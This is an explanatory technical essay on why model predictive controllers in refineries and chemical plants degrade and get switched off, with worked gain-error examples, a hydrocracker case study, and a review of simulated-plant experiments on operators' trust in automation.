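According to Oil & Gas Journal, the people who commission controllers often leave for new projects after little or no overlap with the support staff, and their documentation is often inadequate. A large controller has hundreds of models, so a successor may need days or weeks to find a faulty one. Darby and colleagues say that such problems, if uncorrected, leave an MPC with a low service factor or permanently switched off.

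Users in the Japanese survey seemed to worry even more about losing knowledge than about the decline itself. Of the answers about maintenance problems, 44 percent were the transfer of engineering technology from skilled engineers to others, and 33 percent were the response to performance deterioration. Forbes and colleagues later reported the second figure as the share of users who considered deterioration a major problem. But the percentages for the five answers add up to 100, so respondents probably chose only their main problem. Many of the other 67 percent may have had deteriorating controllers too.

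### How a 2.5 percent error can reverse a move

When two MVs have nearly the same effects, a much smaller error can send the controller the wrong way. An invented unit has these gains:

| Effect on | First MV, one unit up | Second MV, one unit up |
|---|---|---|
| First CV | +1 | +0.9 |
| Second CV | +0.9 | +0.8 |

Suppose the controller has to raise the first CV by 1 and hold the second where it is. If *u* and *v* are the moves of the two MVs, it has to solve:

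- first CV: *u* + 0.9*v* = 1
- second CV: 0.9*u* + 0.8*v* = 0

The answer is *u* = −80 and *v* = +90. The moves are very large because their effects almost cancel, with one lowering the first CV by 80 and the other raising it by 81.

If the last gain is 0.82 instead of 0.80, the answer is *u* = +82 and *v* = −90, so a 2.5 percent error in one of the four gains reverses both moves. At exactly 0.81 there is no answer, because the second CV then always moves 0.9 times as far as the first and the controller can't move them independently.

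Feedback doesn't help here as it did on the de-ethanizer. If the model's gain is 0.80 but the true gain is 0.82, the controller makes its moves of −80 and +90, and the first CV rises by 1 as planned, but the second rises by 1.8 instead of staying still. To bring it down, the controller makes further moves of −162 and +180, which raise it by another 1.8, and each later correction doubles the error again. Smaller steps only slow this down, because each one still moves the second CV the wrong way.

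On a real unit, an MV would reach a limit before moving that far. The operator would see two MVs moving in opposite directions while the product got worse, and would be right to switch the controller off.

The de-ethanizer doesn't have this weakness. More feed raises its ethane and more steam lowers it, so the two MVs have clearly different effects, and one of the gains would have to change sign before the moves reversed. A distillation column with tight purity targets at both ends is more vulnerable. Its controller adjusts the reflux (condensed liquid returned to the top) and the boilup (vapor driven up from the bottom). More reflux makes the top product purer at the expense of the bottom one, and more boilup does the opposite. Darby and colleagues note that making both products purer takes large increases in both flows.

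A controller can contain a weak pair for years without trouble. Darby and colleagues explain that excessive moves normally appear when the strongest MVs are at their limits and the optimizer has to use weaker ones. An operator who clamps a strong MV to calm the unit can therefore make the controller more erratic. Checking every case in advance is hard because a controller with ten MVs and ten CVs has 2,025 combinations of two MVs with two CVs.

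Small errors can also make the optimizer jump between corners. Kano and Ogawa describe sudden setpoint changes when the line of equal profit runs nearly parallel to a limit. Suppose two feeds compete for the same column capacity, and one earns $30.00 a tonne and the other $29.70. The optimizer gives the first feed as much capacity as it can. If the first feed's capacity use per tonne then rises by 2 percent in the model, the optimizer makes a large move to the second feed for almost no gain in profit.

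### How practitioners avoid weak pairs

Engineers can look for weak pairs before they switch a controller on by calculating the relative gain. This is an MV's effect on a CV when the other MVs stay still, divided by its effect when they move to hold the other CVs constant. In the invented case, raising the first MV by one unit raises the first CV by 1 if the second MV stays still. If the second MV moves to hold the second CV constant, the same increase lowers the first CV by 0.0125. The relative gain is therefore 1 ÷ −0.0125, or −80, compared with 1 for a pair that doesn't interact.

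A second measure is the condition number, the ratio of the plant's strongest response to its weakest for combined moves of a given size. It is about 326 for the invented pair. *Engineering Technique For Successful Advanced Control Of Plants Using Multi-Variable Controller*, a paper from the automation supplier Yokogawa, recommends this check and warns that badly chosen variables make control unstable even if the model fits the process very well.

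Practitioners have several ways to deal with a pair that fails these checks:

- **Keep a temperature loop.** On a column with two purity targets, engineers can let a regulatory loop adjust the boilup to hold a temperature near the bottom, and let the MPC set that temperature. If the temperature follows the bottom purity closely, reflux has almost no effect on that purity. In the invented case, this would be like replacing the lower 0.9 with zero. The controller would then move the first MV by +1 and leave the second alone, whether the last gain was 0.80 or 0.82.
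- **Fix the ratio of the gains.** Engineers can set the last gain to 0.81 deliberately, so that the optimizer treats the two CVs as moving together and stops trying to separate them. If the plant really could separate them, it loses whatever profit that would have earned.
- **Ignore weak responses.** Some software discards any combination of moves whose effect is below a set tolerance. In the invented case, the controller would move the MVs by only +0.31 and +0.28. This avoids the violent moves, but it raises the first CV by 0.56 instead of 1 and the second by 0.50 instead of zero.

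Darby and colleagues consider neither screening pairs nor the tolerance method completely satisfactory. Screening takes a lot of time, and tolerances can have unexpected effects, as the last example suggests.

Better tests can help too. Engineers usually move the MVs independently, which reveals little about weak responses when the measurements are noisy. Moving them together works better. On the invented unit, moving the first MV by −8 and the second by +9 would leave the second CV unchanged if the last gain were 0.80 and raise it by 0.18 if it were 0.82. Moving only the second MV by 9 would show the same difference but push the second CV more than 7 units off target.

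### The Grangemouth hydrocracker

The BP hydrocracker at Grangemouth, where four badly tuned loops helped keep an MPC at its limits, had several of these problems at once. BP installed the MPC and its feed optimizer in 1994. In 1998 it moved both to newer software without new step tests or models, which Desborough and Miller say is common in such upgrades. The feed source and the desired product mix changed in the same year, and the reactor temperatures began to oscillate.

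The oscillation started in the second-stage reactor, which cracks oil the first stage left unconverted. The unit recycles oil through this reactor, so the swings spread around the recycle loop and into the main distillation column.

BP wanted to avoid the cost, time and extra staff work of a complete retest and redesign, so a vendor's consultant who knew both hydrocrackers and MPC instead studied the active limits, operating data and tuning. A restricted test then supplied a few updated models. These models, the retuned loops and the changed temperature limits together got the feed optimizer running again.

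The case is good evidence that engineers can revive an outdated controller without rebuilding it, but weaker evidence of how long such a repair lasts, because the published throughput chart covers only two weeks in January 1999. Desborough and Miller call the case a typical maintenance problem, but the repair depended on an expert many plants wouldn't have.

The models may not have been the main fault at Grangemouth. Honeywell interviewed customers and found that MPC problems usually came from processes that were hard to operate, and less often from model errors or tuning. This fits what staff at the Burnaby Refinery told Elnawawi. A retest does not fix a sticking valve, and it can do harm if the new model includes the sticking and someone later repairs the valve.

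### How quickly controllers lose their value

Two figures for the speed of decline circulate widely, and neither has a published sample behind it.

Shook wrote in Oil & Gas Journal that it was common to find model predictive controllers and slower plant optimizers delivering only half their original value within three years. He cited *Sustaining Benefits of Automation*, which Treiber, Sattelmaier and Starling presented at a chemical engineering conference in 2003. He doesn't say how many applications they examined or how they measured value. His claim also doesn't establish an average loss, since it would be true if a quarter of controllers had lost half their value and the rest had lost none.

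The second figure comes from *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (Control Global, 2020), by Mayo, Rhinehart and Madihally. They write that about 65 percent of projects are off in the second and third years where plants don't maintain their models regularly. They cite Shook's article, a 2018 private communication and a 2008 report by the consulting firm ARC Advisory Group, but don't say what each contributed.

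The number probably comes from Shook, whose two failure rates (25 percent within months and another 40 percent within about three years) add up to 65 percent. If that is the origin, the meaning has changed in two ways:

- Shook's 65 percent is a share of all applications. Control Global applies it only to those without regular maintenance.
- Shook's first 25 percent fail within months, so most of them would be off before the second year.

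Mayo and his colleagues say that performance declines very little early in a project's life but substantially later. A controller that fails within months is therefore more likely to have been poorly designed or commissioned than to have an outdated model, and periodic recalibration might not have prevented the failure.

They also estimate that fixing the maintenance problem would be worth about $56 billion a year to the world's chemical industry. They start with annual sales of $4 trillion and assume that 35 percent of capacity lacks working APC but could benefit from it, and that production there would rise by 4 percent. This overstates the benefit, because they count the full selling price of the extra product without subtracting the cost of making it.

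The two figures give a rough idea of practitioners' experience, but they don't establish a rate of decline that a plant could use to schedule maintenance.

### Whether engineers can keep the models accurate

Kern thinks the main problem is relying on models, and that better maintenance won't solve it. In *What has industry learned about model-based multivariable control?*, he argues that most models are short-lived and many are "essentially a moving target", because they depend on feedstocks, feed rates, product grades, equipment and catalyst. In Control Global's *Reimagine the advanced process control paradigm* (2018), he says that models often can't be kept accurate.

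He also rejects automatic updating, because a model fitted to the last disturbance may be wrong for the next one. He says self-tuning single loops have largely fallen out of use for this reason. He recommends relying on feedback and dropping more than 90 percent of the models. His company sells a controller that works this way.

In 2015, Forbes and colleagues, one of whom worked for Honeywell, described deteriorating MPC performance as a growing concern among users. Vendors had long expected to prevent this. In an overly optimistic forecast in Oil & Gas Journal in 2003, Canney of Aspen Technology wrote that monitoring, automated testing and adaptive control promised to eliminate susceptibility to poor performance, and that controllers would no longer be turned off because conditions had changed. *Maintaining MPC Benefits for Years*, a 2010 conference abstract, made a similar case for maintenance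 partnerships between software companies and their customers.

Automated testing improved in those years. The software adds small steps to several manipulated variables while the model predictive controller keeps running. It sizes the steps to stand out from the noise and is designed to keep every variable within its limits. Forbes and colleagues describe such a test on a catalytic reformer at a Saudi Aramco refinery. The test moved seven inputs at once and took about four days, much less time than the original test, which was run with the controller off. Engineers started building models after the first day.

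A shorter test removes one reason for putting off maintenance. Desborough and Miller put the engineering cost of testing at $250 to $1,000 per model, where each model describes one MV's effect on one CV, not counting disruption to the process. At those prices, now more than twenty years old, fully retesting a controller with 300 models would cost $75,000 to $300,000.

The reformer test was still not fully automatic. According to Forbes and colleagues, tools for discarding bad stretches of data were not yet mature, and estimates of the delay before a CV responds were sometimes wrong. Most packages could load a new model into a running controller, but engineers first had to check the important models and work out what had changed in the plant, or they couldn't support the controller afterwards. At least one vendor let users bound the ratios between gains, which would help prevent a retest from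 creating a weak pair like the one above.

An EU-funded research project also tried to automate MPC maintenance and reduce its cost. Chemical Processing's *Project Aims to Bolster Model-Based Control* reports that the project produced prototypes and that its organizers held a workshop on what further research was needed and who would pay for it.

The best measured example of automatic updating in this literature concerns estimators, which calculate a product's composition from other readings between laboratory analyses. Kano and Ogawa report that a laboratory at Showa Denko's Oita plant in Japan measured the aromatics in a gasoline stream about once a day. Researchers tried two estimators on 300 days of data. One updated its model every 24 hours, but its estimates stayed biased after a compressor's pressure changed on about day 100. The other built a new local model for each estimate from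 past data with similar relationships between the variables, and its typical error was about a third smaller (0.90 percentage points against 1.33).

The Oita result partly supports both sides. Routine updating failed after a sudden change, as Kern would predict, but a better method recovered much of the accuracy. Kano and Ogawa add that if the plant runs in a narrow range, a continually updated model can fit that range too closely and then fail outside it.

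Forbes and colleagues disagree with Kern about the facts as well as the remedy. They say most chemical processes don't change very quickly or often, so there is little need for fast automatic adaptation. If they are right, periodic testing is enough for most units. Suppose aging catalyst weakens one gain by 2 percent a month relative to the others. After a year that gain is off by about 21 percent, and a controller with clearly different MVs should tolerate the error. A pair of MVs that reverses with a 2.5 percent error would be unsafe within two months, but engineers should already have removed it.

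If conditions change every few days, the results of a four-day test would be out of date almost as soon as it ended. But if the same conditions recur, engineers can store a model for each set. Paper machines switch models between groups of paper grades, and ethylene plants use different furnace models for each major type of feed. In the Japanese survey, switching between several linear models was the most popular way to handle changing or nonlinear processes (28 percent), ahead of adding an adaptive function to MPC (18 percent). Kern's argument is strongest for units whose conditions change often and don't repeat.

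Feedback has limits too. Kern's method still requires the direction of each MV's effect. In the invented case, all four gains are positive whether the last one is 0.80 or 0.82, yet the correct moves for those two values are in opposite directions. Feedback also acts only after an error appears, which is a serious drawback when a CV takes an hour to respond.

Users' experience gives some support to regular maintenance. Mitsubishi Chemical had 169 MPCs by Kano and Ogawa's count. According to its conference paper *Keeping Advanced Process Control (APC) Performance*, the company made maintenance a daily task and was looking for ways to detect deterioration sooner. Emerson claims that controllers built into the plant's main control system have nearly 100 percent uptime years after installation, without outside consultants. But Emerson sells those controllers, and uptime figures don't show whether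 operators have clamped them.

Forbes and colleagues (2015) and Kern's Control Global article (2018) are too old to show how well the re-testing tools on sale in 2026 work. Plants that retest their controllers already have the data to work out how quickly models go out of date, because each test produces new gains to compare with the old ones. Forbes and colleagues say engineers routinely make this comparison, but neither they nor Kern reports how large the changes were.

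## Trust experiments on simulated process plants

Repairing a controller doesn't bring it back into use if the operators no longer trust it. To study how people lose and regain that trust, psychologists have had them run small simulated plants in which the experimenter decides when the automation fails and by how much. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of this research, defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by relying on it. The review treats use of the automation separately, as a behavior, because it depends on more than trust. An operator who trusts a controller may still leave it off if there is no time to switch it on or if doing so takes more effort than it saves.

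### Running a simulated pasteurizer

The best-known of these plants is a milk pasteurizer. Jieun Lee (2020) describes it in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* because she reprogrammed it for her doctoral thesis to repeat an experiment by Muir and Moray.

Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it through a steam heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85°C counts as product. Colder milk goes back to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The participant tries to turn as much milk as possible into product without letting the vat run dry, because an empty vat shuts the plant down.

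Participants always set the steam by hand, but they can run the pump in manual or automatic mode. In manual mode they type in a flow rate, and in automatic mode the pump matches its rate to the incoming milk. They can switch modes whenever they like, so the share of time they spend in automatic mode shows how much they rely on it.

Jieun Lee gave the pump two kinds of fault, as Muir and Moray had. A control fault made it deliver either 10 percent more flow than requested or the requested flow with a small random error. A display fault made the reading wrong in one of the same two ways but did not affect the flow. The control and the display could each also be accurate, which gave nine combinations.

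Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba trained for between 8 and 17 sessions and then ran each of the nine plants four times. After every run they marked on a 100 mm line how much they trusted the pump, and answered similar questions about its competence, predictability and other qualities. Three students let the vat run dry, so the results come from the other nine students.

### When trust falls but output doesn't

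Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, reported that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. A display fault can be such a sign, because the pump still delivers the right flow while its reading is wrong. Muir and Moray's two experiments had fewer participants than Jieun Lee recruited.

Her results partly agree. The table averages her nine plants' scores by type of fault. The score is the percentage of the milk leaving the vat that became product.

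| Condition | Trust (0–100) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Display accurate | 83.0 | 93.5 |
| Display 10% high | 79.0 | 94.4 |
| Display with random error | 74.9 | 92.8 |
| Flow accurate | 80.3 | 95.1 |
| Flow 10% above request | 76.3 | 90.8 |
| Flow with random error | 80.3 | 94.9 |

When the pump's display was randomly wrong, trust in the pump fell by 8 points, although the score hardly changed. When the pump delivered 10 percent too much, the score fell by more than 4 points but trust fell by only 4. The effect of the display on trust was statistically significant and the effect of the flow was not, so the results only partly support the claim that *any* sign of incompetence lowers trust. The experiment could have missed a real effect, because it had only nine participants and the random flow error was very small. Some of the students also never noticed that anything was wrong, and those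 who did couldn't tell the control faults from the display faults.

The display result matters for MPC because operators judge a controller largely by what they see on its screen. If the ethane estimate on the de-ethanizer jumped from minute to minute, operators might lose trust in the controller even while the product stayed within specification.

Muir and Moray also found that when one function of an automatic component failed, participants trusted its other function less, but their trust in a separate automatic component of the same plant didn't change. If operators treat an MPC as one component, a single bad model could make them distrust the whole controller but not the one on the next unit. This would be a further argument for dividing a large MPC into smaller ones, as Forbes and colleagues suggest, though a finding from a simulated pump may well not hold for a controller with dozens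 of variables.

Participants also watched the automation more closely when they trusted it less. An operator who distrusts a controller but leaves it on therefore has the extra work of supervising it. Switching it off or clamping it removes that work.

Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between trust and use. Participants used automation they trusted and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. Jieun Lee found a weaker link, with trust correlating at 0.31 with time in automatic and −0.48 with the number of manual changes to the pump. Lee's figures pool 324 runs by nine people, three of whom used only manual control and three only automatic. They mostly compare people with different habits, so they are poor evidence that a loss of trust made anyone switch.

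### How trust falls and recovers after a fault

Lee and Moray followed trust from one run to the next on a semi-automatic pasteurizer, and in 1992 they published an equation for it that they called a trust transfer function. Raeth and Reising (1998), in _Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation_, reprint it with its coefficients. They were US Air Force researchers who wanted to predict how much work a fighter pilot would hand over to automation. With *T* for trust, *F* for fault size and *P* for performance, the equation is:

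T(now) = 0.570 T(last) − 0.740 [F(now) − 0.400 F(last)] + 0.062 [P(now) − 0.210 P(last)]

Trust runs from 1 to 10, and performance is a percentage of the best possible. Fault size is coded from 1 to 4, for an average difference of 15, 20, 30 or 35 percent between what the participant asked for and what the system delivered. One step is about six minutes.

The first term carries over 57 percent of the previous trust, so a fault continues to affect trust after it ends. The second subtracts 0.74 for each step in fault size, then restores 40 percent of that loss in the next run. The third subtracts 0.62 for every 10 points of lost performance and later restores about a fifth of that. According to Raeth and Reising, Lee and Moray found that adding runs from further back didn't improve the fit.

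The equation has no constant term. Taken literally, it would put trust above 10, the top of the scale, whenever performance stayed above about 88 percent with no faults. Using the equation for changes from a participant's normal level of trust is safer.

Suppose a fault of size 3 appears for one run and lowers performance by 10 points, after which everything returns to normal. In the first run trust changes by:

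−0.740 × 3 − 0.062 × 10 = −2.84

In the second run, the fault has gone but its aftereffects remain:

0.570 × (−2.84) + 0.296 × 3 + 0.013 × 10 = −0.60

From then on, the shortfall after each run is 57 percent of what it was after the run before. The second column of figures repeats the calculation for a fault that lasts five runs.

| Run | Fault in run 1 only | Fault in runs 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
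| 1 | −2.84 | −2.84 |
| 2 | −0.60 | −3.44 |
| 3 | −0.34 | −3.78 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −3.98 |
| 5 | −0.11 | −4.09 |
| 6 | −0.06 | −1.31 |
| 7 | −0.04 | −0.75 |
| 8 | −0.02 | −0.43 |

In both cases, most of the lost trust returns in the first run without a fault. The remaining loss is larger after the longer fault, and it takes three more runs to fall from 1.31 points to about a quarter of a point.

Jieun Lee summarizes Lee and Moray's findings on continuing faults a little differently. In her summary, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered while the fault continued. In the table, trust keeps falling throughout the fault. The two accounts are consistent if participants learn to work around the fault. Suppose the same fault first lowers performance by 40 points, and the participant then recovers all 40 while the pump is still faulty. Trust drops by 4.7, then climbs back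 to about 3.1 below normal, where it stays until someone fixes the pump.

On a real unit, this would mean that an operator who learns to cope with a bad controller regains some trust in it, but less than a repair would restore. However, the equation was fitted to ratings from people who had just learned the task, and its recovery times are too short to apply to a control room.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

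A person who distrusts the automation may still use it if they trust their own control even less. Lee and Moray therefore asked participants to rate their self-confidence in running the plant by hand, and published a second model in 1994. Raeth and Reising give its form:

automatic use now = φ × automatic use last time + A × (trust − self-confidence) + B × individual bias + random effects

Here φ measures how strongly people stick to what they did before, and individual bias is how inclined a person is to use automation in general. Raeth and Reising tried two sets of weights for φ, A and B, one for an experienced pilot and one for an inexperienced one. They chose these weights themselves, so there are no measured coefficients to put into an example.

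In this model, operators who trust a controller equally can still lean different ways, because the choice depends on trust minus self-confidence. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a controller at 5 out of 10. One has run the column by hand for twenty years and rates their own ability at 8, while the other is new and rates theirs at 2. The difference is −3 for the first, who leans toward manual, and +3 for the second, who leans toward automatic. If a fault then lowers trust by 2.84, as in the example above, the differences become −5.84 and +0.16, so the new operator still leans very slightly toward automatic.

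The evidence for the model is fairly strong by the standards of this field. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), by John Lee, who also co-wrote Lee and Moray and Lee and See, reports four pasteurizer experiments. In the second, a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much participants used three automatic controllers. The third gave similar results with different faults, and participants' individual biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

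Some of that success probably comes from the φ term. People tend to stay in whatever mode they are in, so a model that includes their last choice will predict the next one quite well even if trust has little effect on that choice. The percentages are for the whole model, so they can't be used to tell how much trust and self-confidence contribute.

### Why people switch all at once

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, used a later version of the plant that pasteurizes orange juice. Participants could monitor or adjust the feed pump, the steam pump and the heater, and could take over from the automation at any time. Twenty-four people completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. The second and third days each began with six normal trials, followed by ten in which either automatic or manual control became faulty. The faults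 grew as the trials went on.

More participants switched to manual control as the faults in the automation grew. Within a trial, they tended to spend either all of their time in automatic or none of it.

To explain this, Gao and Lee added a threshold. In their model, preference is trust minus self-confidence, and at each step it moves only part of the way toward the true difference between automatic and manual performance. A person switches to manual when preference falls below −0.27 and returns to automatic when it rises above +0.27. Between those values, they stay in whichever mode they are already using.

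Suppose the automation is better than manual control by 0.4, a fault makes it worse by 0.4, and preference closes half the gap at each step. Leaving out random variation:

| Step | Automation compared with manual | Preference | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | +0.4 | +0.40 | Automatic |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.00 | Automatic |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.20 | Automatic |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.30 | Manual |
| 4 (fault repaired) | +0.4 | +0.05 | Manual |
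| 5 | +0.4 | +0.23 | Manual |
| 6 | +0.4 | +0.31 | Automatic |

At steps 4 and 5 the person already slightly prefers the automation, but stays in manual because the preference isn't strong enough to make them switch. An engineer who asked the night shift about a repaired controller could hear that it seemed fine and still find it switched off.

The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variation in the four conditions of the experiment. Gao and Lee fitted some of its settings to the same data, so the result shows that the model can describe the behavior but doesn't test whether it can predict new behavior.

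Half of the participants heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, while the others heard unrelated noise. Those who heard the informative sound adjusted both their trust in the automation and their use of it faster when it failed. This is better evidence than most of the work on MPC displays provides, because it compares how two groups used the automation. It also supports that work's argument that people rely on a controller more appropriately when they can perceive how well it is doing, which includes ceasing to use it sooner when it goes wrong.

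Growing faults are the closest these experiments come to the slow decline of an MPC model. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, studied gradual change more directly, but with a task that has little in common with running a plant. Participants had to identify the dominant color in a display, helped by an automated recommendation whose reliability changed over 300 trials. In one experiment, reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell for the other. A person can ignore one bad recommendation and accept the next, but the operator of a deteriorating controller has to decide whether to leave it running between errors. The results would therefore apply better to a drifting ethane estimate than to the controller that uses it.

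### Trusting a person and trusting a controller

*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared how people delegate work to automation and to human partners in two simulated process control experiments. In the first, participants gave more work to partners they trusted more, and this relationship was stronger for automation than for human partners.

The second experiment suggested a reason. When participants worked with a human partner, the division of work depended heavily on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to that partner, but this made no difference when they worked with automation.

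That fits what happens in a control room. If an operator takes a job back from a colleague, the colleague may be offended or think less of the operator. Nobody is offended when an operator switches off an MPC, unless its engineer has worked closely with the crew. Lewandowsky and his colleagues didn't study the engineers responsible for a controller, so it is an open question whether operators would show the software some of the consideration they show its engineer.

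### The order in which trust develops

Muir and Moray's study is also known for its finding on how the basis of trust changes over time. Muir had adapted a theory of trust between people, and expected trust in a machine to depend first on predictability (whether its behavior is consistent), then on dependability (whether a person can count on it) and finally on faith (whether it will cope with situations that haven't come up yet). The experiment found the reverse, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability.

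This is the finding that failed to replicate. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a conference paper that set out the plan for a repeat of the experiment, predicted that faith would come first, so the researchers expected to confirm Muir and Moray. Jieun Lee instead found dependability ahead at every stage. The table gives the share of the variation in overall trust that each rating explained by itself:

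| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| First training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| Last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| Last run with no faults, in the main experiment | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Long, Lee and colleagues then ran two more experiments with the reprogrammed simulation in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, the second with engineering students like those in the original study. In both, dependability again came first, and predictability and faith became important later. The replications aren't fully independent, since Jieun Lee and her supervisor, Makoto Itoh, also worked on this paper, but they give good reason to stop citing the order faith, dependability, predictability as established.

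The ratings give less reason to conclude that dependability is the true basis of trust. The dependability question asked how far participants could count on the pump to do its job, and the overall question asked how far they trusted it. These questions are nearly the same, so matching answers are unsurprising. The ratings were also so closely related that Jieun Lee had to run separate analyses to distinguish them, using answers from only nine people.

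Muir and Moray had also found that trust depended mainly on competence, which meant delivering the requested flow. In Jieun Lee's data, responsibility, which meant keeping the right volume in the vat, predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine plants. The two ratings were strongly correlated, so this disagreement matters less than the first.

The replications were not designed to test the trust transfer function or the model of trust and self-confidence. They did not reproduce the order of faith, dependability and predictability, but this is not evidence against either equation, because neither uses those three ratings.

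The old and new studies differed most in how much people used the automation. Jieun Lee's participants kept the pump in automatic 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.67 percent in Muir and Moray's experiment. She suggests that people had become used to automation in the three decades between the studies, or that her students lacked confidence in manual control. In interviews, the students said they chose automatic because the task was hard and they expected better scores with it.

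Jieun Lee's statistical test makes the gap look more certain than it is. It seems to have compared the averages of the nine plants, which were all close to 64 percent, although individual students differed enormously. The gap is probably real, but the simulation had changed too. Lee had to guess some of its settings, and she used a normal pump rate of 20 liters a second where a picture of the original shows 80. Any of these differences could affect how easy people find it to run the pump by hand. The share of time in automatic therefore depends too much on the people and the set-up to predict how long operators will leave an MPC on.

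### From students to experienced operators

An operator with years on one unit differs from these participants most obviously in self-confidence. The students in Tsukuba relied on the automatic pump partly because they doubted they could do better. Someone who ran the de-ethanizer by hand before the MPC was installed has no such doubt, and Lee and Moray's second model predicts that this operator will need to trust the controller much more before leaving it on. The model also predicts that an operator who has never run the unit by hand will keep a poor controller on for too long.

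Some evidence comes from working professionals in other industries. Raeth and Reising cite experiments by Victor Riley that partly support the idea that experienced pilots use automation more than inexperienced ones, even after it fails. Self-confidence alone would suggest the opposite, but perhaps pilots differ because they train with automation throughout their careers. Riley also thought that people who can do a task by hand would switch failing automation off quickly and turn it back on slowly. Jieun Lee describes a 2018 study by Balfe and colleagues, which found that predictability was an important part of professional rail operators' trust in real automation. She suggests that her own participants, unlike rail operators, could ignore small errors because nothing bad would happen to them.

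Experienced operators also remember for longer than the trust transfer function allows. In the equation, less than half a percent of any change in trust remains after ten six-minute runs, or one hour, so it can't represent an operator who still distrusts a controller because it flooded the column two winters ago. Raeth and Reising tried to allow for experience by giving their simulated veterans a longer memory. After a series of seven failures, the veterans had lost less trust than the novices but took about 17 minutes longer to get back to 90 percent. This result follows from the assumption about memory, and no pilots took part, but it plausibly describes how a crew might treat a controller with a long record of trouble.

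The faults in the experiments were also simpler than the ones operators complain about. A pump that delivers 10 percent too much is faulty, so a participant who notices is right to trust it less. The feed cut at the Burnaby Refinery looked wrong but had a good reason. None of the pasteurizer experiments described here tested how people respond to a correct move they can't explain, which may be the most common way for operators to lose trust in a healthy MPC. Muir and Moray's finding that trust can fall while output is unaffected is indirect evidence that such moves would damage trust.

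Participants also could not clamp a variable by narrowing its limits. They could only choose between automatic and manual, and Gao and Lee's all-or-nothing result partly reflects that. An operator who can narrow one limit can act on a small loss of trust before it reaches the threshold for switching the controller off. If the threshold model is right, clamping should start earlier than switching off and be more common, and a plant that records only the service factor would miss the first signs of distrust.

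The experiments offer one convincing reason why a controller stays off. Every trial of the orange-juice plant began in automatic, so even participants who distrusted the automation saw at least briefly how it was performing. Gao and Lee point out that operators can see how well some automation works only while they are using it. In their model, an operator who has switched such automation off gets no new information about it, and their beliefs about it slowly return to what they were at the start. An MPC is largely of this kind. If an operator switches it off on Monday and an engineer repairs it on Tuesday, Wednesday's crew can still judge it only by how it behaved on Monday, and it is not switched back on by the start of a new trial, as it would be in the experiments.

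## Use, misuse, disuse and abuse applied to controller switch-off

A controller that stays off because nobody gives it another chance costs the plant money only if it would have run the unit better than the operators do. The usual terms for telling good switch-offs from bad ones come from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people work with automation. They defined four:

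- Use is a person's choice to switch automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk all affect it.
- Misuse is relying on automation too much, for instance by failing to monitor it. It is more likely when people are busy with other tasks.
- Disuse is relying on automation too little. False alarms are a common cause, because people stop responding to a warning that is usually wrong.
- Abuse is automating a task without due regard for the people who have to work with the result. Designers and managers commit it, and it can lead operators into misuse or disuse.

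Parasuraman and Riley also gave the effort of changing modes as a cause, according to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001). If changing takes a lot of effort, people tend to stay in the mode they started in, which produces misuse if they started in automatic and disuse if they started in manual.

Dzindolet and her colleagues classify ignoring an aid as disuse when relying on it would bring larger gains or smaller losses, and relying on an aid as misuse when ignoring it would be better. The right term for a switch-off therefore depends on what the controller would have done if the operator had left it on.

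### Which term fits which case

Several of the reasons Boder lists for switching off can be sorted this way. The table adds a case he doesn't discuss, in which a crew relies on a faulty analyzer.

| What happens | Would the controller have done better? | Term |
|---|---|---|
| An operator switches off a sound controller because they prefer running the unit by hand | Yes | Disuse |
| An operator switches off a controller that lacks an important constraint | No | Correct use |
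| A crew leaves a controller on while its ethane analyzer reads too low | No | Misuse |
| An operator switches off a whole controller because one part is faulty | In part | Correct use for the faulty part, disuse for the rest |
| A site leaves one shift out of the training, and that shift switches the controller off | Yes | Disuse by the shift, arguably abuse by the site |

Switching off a controller that is missing a constraint it needs is the clearest example of an operator using their authority correctly. Suppose the de-ethanizer's condenser has fouled and can no longer handle much extra vapor. If nobody has added this limit to the controller, it will go on raising the feed until the column's pressure climbs. The operator knows about the limit and can switch the controller off. Boder notes that such a constraint may have been missing from the start or become important later.

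Operators who switch off the whole controller because of one fault may not have considered a smaller step, such as dropping one variable. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists a similar failure among the causes of misuse and disuse, namely not recognizing that both automated and manual options are available.

The untrained shift is harder to classify. Boder says its operators have a legitimate reason to switch the controller off even though it works. They can't tell a correct move from a dangerous one, so switching it off is a sensible precaution even if it loses money. Calling this disuse describes the loss accurately but doesn't identify who should have prevented it.

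The term disuse requires comparing operators' trust in automation with how well it works, but some published examples lack this comparison. In 1988, Shoshana Zuboff described paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Lee and See cite them as people unwilling to trust automation enough, but don't report how well the controllers worked. Wrist's account of unreliable mill instruments and McKinsey's account of a mill with uncalibrated sensors suggest that operators in some mills had good reason to reject automated controllers.

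### When leaving the controller on pays

An invented controller earns $2,400 a shift more than an operator running the unit by hand. Occasionally it makes a bad move that floods a column and costs $50,000. If *p* is the chance of a bad move during a shift, the expected gain from leaving the controller on is:

2,400 − 50,000*p*

This is positive if *p* is below 2,400 ÷ 50,000, or 4.8 percent, so the controller is worth leaving on if it makes a bad move less often than about one shift in 21.

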